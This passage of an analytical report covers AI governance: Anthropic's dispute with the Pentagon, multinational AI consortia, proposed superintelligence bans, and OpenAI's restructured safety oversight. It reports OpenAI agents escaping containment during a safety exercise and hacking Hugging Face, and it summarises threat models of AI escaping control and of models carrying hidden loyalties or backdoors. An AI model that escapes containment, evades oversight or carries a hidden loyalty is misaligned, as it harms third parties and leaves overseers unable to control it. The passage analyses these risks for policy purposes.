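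The majority could point to Hegseth's January order, which applied to every supplier, so it was not aimed at Anthropic's opinions. Lin relied on what officials said and did around the designation. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance". On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from trading with Anthropic. Lin's account is more convincing on that point.

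The majority's argument about technical risk was stronger than it might seem. Anthropic has no remote switch and cannot change an installed model, but the Pentagon will want newer ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them. But the same is true of every supplier. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also tests each version before using it.

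The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 law referred to deceptive acts such as sabotage, not to a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

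On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans.

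### What a private mission could and could not do

Anthropic's main power in the dispute was that it could refuse to sell. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it had no technical way to stop uses that its two bans forbade. By refusing the new clause, it avoided agreeing to uses it thought wrong. Losing the Pentagon's business did not ruin the company, which raised a record sum from investors in November while the D.C. Circuit's ruling was still in force.

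The refusal did much less to limit the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all made deals. A binding mission can keep a company from taking part in a particular use, but a government with several suppliers can go to another one. If the government had only one possible supplier, a refusal would matter far more, and officials would have a stronger reason to override it.

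Anthropic's unusual structure did little to help it in court. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the two bans would "erode the very purpose" of the company, but the claims it won in California rested on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of a statute, which any ordinary company could have invoked. Neither the public benefit named in its certificate nor the trust's right to choose directors could stop the government from treating it as a security risk.

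The dispute also undermines the argument for state control that a government answers to the law while a company answers to itself. A court found that the US government broke the law to punish a critic, and Anthropic could prove it only because it was a separate company with its own lawyers and a right to sue. A state laboratory's staff could resign or report wrongdoing, but the laboratory could not take the president to court over how he used its models. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

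### Joint control by several states

A project run by one state would frighten others. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke China to sabotage it or race harder. A project run jointly by several states might seem less threatening, at least to its members.

Many proposals are modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments own CERN, and it pays no dividends. Its member states contribute in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on its council. CERN does no military work and makes its results public.

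Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Member states would jointly support one highly secure laboratory, and a global moratorium would bar everyone else from developing the most advanced AI. The laboratory would share the benefits widely. Unlike MAGIC, CERN publishes its work and has no power to forbid physics research elsewhere.

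The United States would be hard to persuade to accept one vote per state. It has most of the leading developers, but if it joined a laboratory with nineteen other states under CERN's rule, it would have 5% of the votes. The laboratory would also be hard to fund. Anthropic pays SpaceX more for computing power every two months than CERN spends in a year, so a laboratory for advanced AI would need a budget many times larger than CERN's, and governments would have to approve it every year.

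In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look for a model that a powerful state might accept, and point to Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. They think it is a closer match than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses. Each member's vote in Intelsat depended on how large a share it owned.

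When Intelsat began in 1964, an American company, Comsat, held 61% of the votes. Western European members had 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%. An important decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5% more:

61% + 12.5% = 73.5%.

The United States could therefore block any decision, since all the others together had only 39% of the votes. But it could not act alone. Australia, Canada and Japan had too few votes to make up the 12.5%, so it always needed some European support. If the Europeans voted together, they had a veto too.

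New rules that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any one member's vote at 40%. A decision needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members, however many votes they held. A member with 40% could block the first route by itself but needed three allies to block the second, so the United States could be outvoted under the rules it had accepted.

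Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will share control of a commercial technology when it gets allies, customers and money in return. It is weaker evidence for AI. The United States gave up some control of satellites once the system worked and other countries had become important users, but the early months of superintelligence might be when control mattered most. The Soviet Union also stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik. The two satellite networks could coexist safely, but if China responded to a Western AI consortium in the same way, two large projects would be racing each other.

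### Prohibition until someone can show it is safe

Some people think nobody should control superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape its makers' control and kill everyone. If they are right, the outcome would be the same whether a charity, a founder or a president were in charge.

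A larger group supports a prohibition without being sure that superintelligence would be disastrous. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and strong public support for it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. This position puts the burden of proof on developers, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

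On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make such a ban law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In March Sanders had announced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres.

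Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set out the bill's main terms:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency, with a seat in the cabinet, would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
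- A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.
- The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may be its weakest point. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and it might include models already on sale, as Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what the sponsors fear, but it would be harder to test whether a system has this ability.

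The bill has not become law. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published that day, called it "forthcoming". Reason reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

An American ban would not stop DeepSeek, and a ban that only careful countries obeyed could put less careful ones in the lead. Supporters of a ban therefore want a treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require monitoring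 of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

A few companies make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, so governments could probably find most of the large data centres and inspect them. As algorithms improved, though, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power or restrict the research itself. A ban would also delay medicines and other benefits that might come from more capable AI. Whether it is worth that delay depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

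### One controller or several

The main objection to a single project, whether one state or many run it, is that whoever controlled the only superintelligence could use it to seize or keep power illegally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because some refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

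They identify three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader rather than to the law. Someone inside a project could give its systems a secret loyalty that carries over to every copy, including those the army uses. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Both sides of the Pentagon dispute feared something on this list. The Pentagon said it might have to run a black box with "hidden biases or backdoors", which is a fear of secret loyalty. Amodei had written that democracies needed firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude, but it is reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about suppliers in general, and for Amodei to worry about a government whose AI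 systems will do anything its own lawyers call lawful.

A single project makes the third danger worse almost by definition, since nobody outside it has a comparable system. It could also make a secret loyalty harder to find, because no rival would have the means or motive to look for one. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts audit them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest models. A state could adopt all these measures for its own project, but it would rely on officials to enforce rules meant to restrain those same officials.

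The reply is that several companies in a race are more dangerous still. Each has a reason to cut its safety tests short, and one bad release may be enough. If *n* developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If five developers each have an independent 2% risk of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. Suppose that a single project, able to take its time, has an accident risk of only 1%, and that competition among the five would prevent any of them from seizing power. The single project is then safer only if the chance that its controller abuses the power is below about 8.7%. Nobody knows the real figures, and companies that use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers their combined risk. But it would be hard to be confident that the chance of abuse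 is below even 8.7%, because no ruler has ever held such power and the controller would have to remain trustworthy for as long as the advantage lasted.

A single project may not end the race either. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson point out that merging the Western developers would stop them racing each other but could intensify the race with China. A single site would be easier to guard but more tempting to attack. They conclude that merging could either increase or reduce racing and theft, but would clearly worsen the concentration of power.

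Their argument is strongest against a project that one president or chief executive could command, and weaker against a consortium with rules like Intelsat's, where the largest member cannot act alone. Even in a consortium, votes would matter only if the members could check what the laboratory was doing. If the host country's army guarded the building and its citizens ran the computers, the host could ignore a lost vote.

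While a prohibition holds, it gives no one the power that the owner of a superintelligence would have, since an agency that inspects data centres has much less. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift the ban once its two conditions were met, and somebody would then have to control the first permitted project.

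## What OpenAI's restructuring changed in its safety oversight

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is the best-documented case of how a change in corporate structure affects safety oversight. The attorneys general of California and Delaware put their conditions in writing, and critics have since checked OpenAI's conduct against them. The restructuring's effect is hard to isolate, because OpenAI's models became much more capable in the same year and would have been harder to oversee under any structure.

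### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI wanted to turn its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no special say in the business.

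Jennings and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating what that control would mean. Jennings wanted OpenAI to put its mission before profit on safety matters, and she wanted the nonprofit to control the company and get a fair share of the company's money and technology. California signed its agreement on 27 October, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. Their conditions are nearly the same, except that only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state.

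The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests come first | The mission | None; directors balance the mission with profit and other interests | The mission in safety and security decisions; otherwise a balance |
| Who appoints and removes the company's directors | The nonprofit's board runs the business itself | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The Foundation appoints all; it or two-thirds of the shares can remove them |
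| Profit caps | Yes | Not mentioned; OpenAI announced their end in May 2025 | None |
| State oversight | Of the charity and, through it, the whole business | Of a separate charity only | Of the charity, its powers over the company, and 20 written conditions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right beyond the Foundation's safety powers |
| Charity's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold |

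The charity used to run the whole business. It now has a veto over part of it and the right to choose the people who run the rest. This is a large loss of legal power, but the practical loss may be smaller because the old board rarely used its full powers, and its one dramatic attempt, the dismissal of Altman, failed within days. Not For Private Gain also suggests that the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, since they now have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them.

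### What the agreements require

Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, through its Class N stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, rewrite its governance guidelines or sell material assets. However, the Foundation's board may give up the stock, and the agreement's only limit on its reasons for doing so is the directors' general duty to the mission.

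The Foundation shares the power to remove directors. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, holders of two-thirds of the shares can also dismiss them, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation owns a fraction *s* of the shares and votes against a dismissal, the portion of the other shares that must vote for it is

(2/3) / (1 − *s*).

With the Foundation's original 26%, this comes to 90%. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026 may have diluted the Foundation to 22.3%, which would lower the figure to 86%. Microsoft owned about 27% at the restructuring, so it could still prevent a dismissal by siding with the Foundation. If shareholders dismissed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The power to dismiss directors is therefore a weak threat to the Foundation for now, but the threat will grow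 if the Foundation's stake keeps shrinking.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important term OpenAI conceded. Delaware law allows a certificate of incorporation to change how directors manage a company, and OpenAI wrote this rule into its own.

Suppose three more months of tests would make a model safer but cost $5 billion in sales. A director of an ordinary PBC could weigh the $5 billion against the risk, but an OpenAI director may not. The OpenAI director could still argue that a less careful rival would take the lead during the delay, or that OpenAI needs the $5 billion for safety research. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission. A board that wanted to release the model could probably find such an argument that sounded sincere,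 and might believe it.

The agreement also doesn't define "safety and security issue." Releasing a dangerous model clearly is one, but it is less clear whether the term covers a contract with the Pentagon, the amount of computing power set aside for safety research, or lobbying against a safety law. The agreement doesn't specify who decides what counts, either. If the PBC's own board does, it can choose which of its decisions the rule covers.

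### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its four original members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined when he became a director that summer. In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee safety in the development and release of models, Altman left it, and Kolter became its chair. A year later, the attorneys general preserved this existing authority and made it harder to take away.

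Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business, so its board's safety committee could give the business orders. The PBC has its own board, and a committee of another organisation has no automatic authority over it. To preserve the committee's authority, the agreement requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

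The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings, and receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further information on safety and security. This access helps because a committee that learned of a model only when management asked for approval would have little time to investigate. Its value depends on what management tells the PBC's board.

OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. An evenly split committee would block a release only if its consent were required.

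Another gap is that the committee oversees the development of models, but the agreement mentions a power to halt only their release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. A broad reading of "mitigation measures" would let the committee stop tests and training too, and OpenAI could easily say publicly that it accepts that reading.

The committee's powers are also easier to change than those of the Class N stock. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specify how far in advance. If OpenAI amends the contract with the PBC, it only has to send California the amendment "promptly", which might be after the amendment takes effect.

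### Staff, meetings and notice

The PBC must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This would be a strong right if the Foundation were a separate charity, but most of the people who would ask for the resources also sit on the PBC board that would have to supply them. The clause doesn't mention staff for the Safety and Security Committee, although *OpenAI Report Card* implies that it does, so the Foundation has to ask for them.

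Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which means they can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's board decides whether a relationship has that effect. Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their duties to each, which the PBC's chief compliance officer helps teach. It would be better if a Foundation employee taught them where their duty to the charity begins.

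Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC at least four times a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The agreement doesn't list what that information includes, and nobody has to publish what was discussed at the meetings. Bonta alleged in his November 2026 lawsuit over Hugging Face that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). If the allegation is right, the meetings have not given the state the information it needs.

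The PBC must also report to the public at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, a duty that an ordinary Delaware PBC does not have. But OpenAI can choose what to put in the report, and could fill it with grants and new products without discussing the committee.

The last major term is advance notice. The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to any of four changes:

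- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock;
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with an incomplete notice, because it doesn't count as filed. Bonta can also hire experts to study the proposal and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. But the notice requirement gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop a change he disliked or ask a court to stop it. Three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

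Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine for breaking its terms.

### What two directors out of eleven can block

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The table shows what the two can do if they vote together, everyone else opposes them, and Delaware's default voting rules apply.

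| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint or remove a PBC director | 11 Foundation directors | 6 | The two lose, 9–2 |
| Give up the Class N stock | 11 Foundation directors | 6 | The two lose, 9–2 |
| Act by written consent, without a meeting | 11 Foundation directors | 11 | Either one can prevent it |
| Halt a release | Safety and Security Committee, probably 5 | 3 | The two lose, 3–2 |
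| Approve a budget or product at the PBC | 9 PBC directors | 5 | The two may attend but have no vote |

By themselves, Kolter and Christiano can block almost nothing. Either can refuse to sign a written consent, which forces the Foundation's board to meet and discuss a proposal instead of quickly approving it by circulating a document. To defeat a proposal on the full board, they would need four of the nine directors who also serve the PBC to join them.

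Kolter and Christiano have a much better chance of halting a release through the committee. Its other members in September 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all three are still there, Kolter and Christiano need to persuade only one of them. D'Angelo runs a company that buys OpenAI's technology. Neither Seligman nor Nakasone, a retired general, appears on the coalition's list of directors with commercial ties to OpenAI, so a close decision would probably depend on one of those two.

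The full board could respond by changing the committee's membership. The agreement protects the committee's existence and requires a chair who serves only the Foundation, but it doesn't protect any other seat. Nine directors could replace the rest of the committee with people more willing to release a model. They could face legal action if they did this for commercial reasons, because as Foundation directors they owe their duty to the mission. But an attorney general would have to learn of the change and prove the motive.

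Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the PBC's board. Four of them would have to give up their PBC seats for directors who serve only the Foundation to hold a majority of six. The attorneys general asked for two Foundation-only directors, and no one has publicly explained why they chose that number.

One advantage of the overlap is that Foundation directors who sit on the PBC's board learn about the company's plans early and can question the chief executive directly, whereas a wholly separate charity might hear only what the company chose to pass on. But Kolter and Christiano can attend the PBC's board meetings without being members, so more Foundation directors could get the same information that way.

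### How OpenAI has kept the terms

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the new structure in October 2025 as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (Taylor). Not For Private Gain checked that claim in September 2026 by reviewing compliance with twenty terms of the agreements. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as possibly broken by OpenAI: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation resources, and the requirement of an independent majority. The other four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due.

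The coalition bases its doubt about the mission-only rule on the Hugging Face incident. An accident, even a careless one, doesn't prove that directors weighed profit against safety, and there is no public record of their discussions. The "potentially noncompliant" rating is therefore fair only as a request for evidence. The eight presumptions deserve as much attention, because they mean that a well-informed group of lawyers could find nothing to check for 40% of the terms.

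One open term was the appointment of the second director. OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on evaluating advanced models. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

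*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI did it for publicity after the Hugging Face incident. The timing fits that suspicion, but the choice of director was better than the minimum. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a director with expertise in what the Foundation now oversees, and few people have more of it than Christiano. He is also willing to criticize the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

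OpenAI has done less to staff the committee. The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone worked for the committee full time. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and still had no chief executive. OpenAI may have lent the committee staff without announcing it, but the committee would then be relying on people whose careers are at the company it oversees.

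Taylor's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, suggests why this has not been a priority. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". It makes sense for researchers to work at the PBC, which has the models and the computers. But the committee also needs people who can check that research, and it is not obvious from Taylor's answer where they would work.

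Critics disagree about whether the restructuring changed OpenAI's mission. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI removed safety from the mission during the restructuring, citing a February 2026 Fortune article. Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the restructuring and rated the term as met. Both have a point, because they refer to different texts. The short mission statement in the nonprofit's yearly tax return used to include the phrase "safely benefits humanity", and the newer one omits "safely". The agreement protects the purpose in the certificate of incorporation, which is the text a court would apply.

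The change of wording did not remove a legal duty, but it was an odd edit for a charity to make while telling two attorneys general that safety would come first. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, so OpenAI would have trouble persuading Jennings that safety was no longer part of it.

*OpenAI Report Card* also overstates what has happened to OpenAI's safety teams. It claims that OpenAI has dissolved four since the restructuring, but later says that this took about two years. OpenAI closed two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, so the October 2025 restructuring cannot have caused those closures. The most serious recent case is the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says the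 team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's written safety rules have changed too. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI had promised to review that framework at least once a year. In September 2026 the Preparedness Framework still did not describe the new structure or the committee's power to require safety measures.

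Not For Private Gain objects that the newer framework is weaker. For example, the older one applies to models that OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of capability. The newer one mostly covers models released outside the company and lacks that commitment. OpenAI published the newer one under SB 53, which allows fines when a developer breaks its published framework, so the state can most easily enforce the more modest promises. OpenAI has not abandoned the older framework. It paused some training and tests of its Astra model under that framework in August 2026 and promised an update the same month.

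### Directors with interests in OpenAI's partners

OpenAI describes nearly all the directors on both boards as independent, which is true in the narrow sense that Altman is the only manager among them. But *Not For Private Gain* lists six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They are still a majority of the Foundation's board, which has had eleven members since Christiano joined.

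| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer; owns stock in the chip maker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
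| David Vélez | Runs the bank Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT has little to gain from an early release and might lose a lot from an unsafe one. Vélez and Vince may want good terms from OpenAI, but that has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres gain when OpenAI grows faster, so a director who owns part of such a supplier has a personal reason to dislike a pause.

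Altman has the largest such interest. *OpenAI Report Card* values his stake in Helion, which is trying to build fusion power plants, at about $1.7 billion. OpenAI has been in talks to buy electricity from Helion. A US House committee is investigating his dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine them before OpenAI goes public.

A rule that gave major safety decisions to directors without these ties would leave five to vote: Kolter, Christiano, Nakasone, Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann. Kolter and Christiano would then need one more vote for a majority, instead of four. OpenAI could adopt the rule without changing its certificate or replacing anyone.

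Besides its stock, the Foundation has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI's value would have to rise from about $500 billion at the restructuring to about $5 trillion, or by nearly 17% a year over the full fifteen years. EconoTimes puts the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, about a sixth of its total interest in the company.

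Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The concern is reasonable, but the effect is probably small for now, since a three-month delay uses up less than 2% of the fifteen years. The incentive would be stronger near the deadline if OpenAI's value were just short of the target. However, the Foundation's plain stock already gives it much more to lose from a long pause than the warrant does.

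### The planned stock market listing

*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI was considering delaying its listing until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September the company ruled out a listing that year and said it was prioritizing safety, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

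By December OpenAI was expected to go public in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Safety may have influenced the delay, but even before the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had a financial reason to wait, and it still has one.

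If the listing date counts as a safety issue, the agreement requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when choosing the date. OpenAI has not said whether it applied this rule. Its answer would be one of the easiest ways to learn how broadly the company interprets "safety and security".

A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N stock would still carry the right to appoint directors, and OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice before weakening that right. It would not have to give this notice for an ordinary sale of shares that left the Class N rights unchanged. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the committee's contract would both survive a listing.

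A stock market listing would change the pressure on directors more than their legal powers. Delaying a model could cut the share price within hours, and employees with stock they could sell would notice. Shareholders could also sue more easily over the duty to balance interests, because they need far less stock to do so once a PBC is listed. Such a suit should fail if it challenges a genuine safety decision, because the certificate forbids directors from considering profit in those decisions. Directors would therefore have a new reason to define safety decisions broadly, which could help the mission if they were willing to defend that definition in court.

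Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage further. OpenAI's mid-2026 proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake might also reduce it. OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation would have to supply the shares. If the Foundation supplied them, its stake could fall to about 17%, and holders of 81% of the other shares could dismiss a director over its objection.

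### What would show that oversight was kept or lost

The best evidence that oversight had survived would be a release that the committee stopped against management's wishes, even though stopping it cost the company money. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays and caused others by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve what it receives, but not whether it can overrule management. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how long the delays lasted, what they cost and whether management had wanted to release the models sooner.

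OpenAI could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing the committee's contract and the September 2024 resolution, with any security details removed. It could also name the committee's staff and budget. In November 2026 it began letting four outside research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work would strengthen the committee most if they could report to the committee without going through management.

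In autumn 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Whoever is right about the dismissals, the committee relies on employees to tell it about risks, so it has good reason to find out whether they are still willing to do so.

Some signs of failure would be easy to see, such as the board removing Kolter or Christiano from the committee after a disagreement, or the Foundation giving up its Class N stock. A habit of treating difficult questions as commercial, so that the mission-only rule never applied, would be harder to spot. An attorney general could learn more about this by asking for the minutes on one contested release than the public could from annual reports.

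Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI and its rivals by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI has kept the formal powers that the attorneys general negotiated and has appointed a well-qualified person to help use them, but it has not yet given outsiders a way to verify how the committee uses those powers.

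## Whether overseers use their powers against commercial interests

No well-documented case shows a board or trust restraining an AI company against its commercial interests. In such a case, management would have wanted to go ahead with a plan, the overseers would have stopped it, and the company would have lost money as a result. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but not over a particular product. OpenAI has since given up some revenue for safety, but public evidence suggests that its managers made those decisions.

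Overseers who never veto anything may still have influence. If managers expect a safety committee to reject any model below a certain standard, they will not propose a model that falls short, and the committee will have nothing to reject. A committee that would approve anything will also have no vetoes on its record. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know what managers expected the committee to do, which companies rarely reveal.

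### Five days in November 2023

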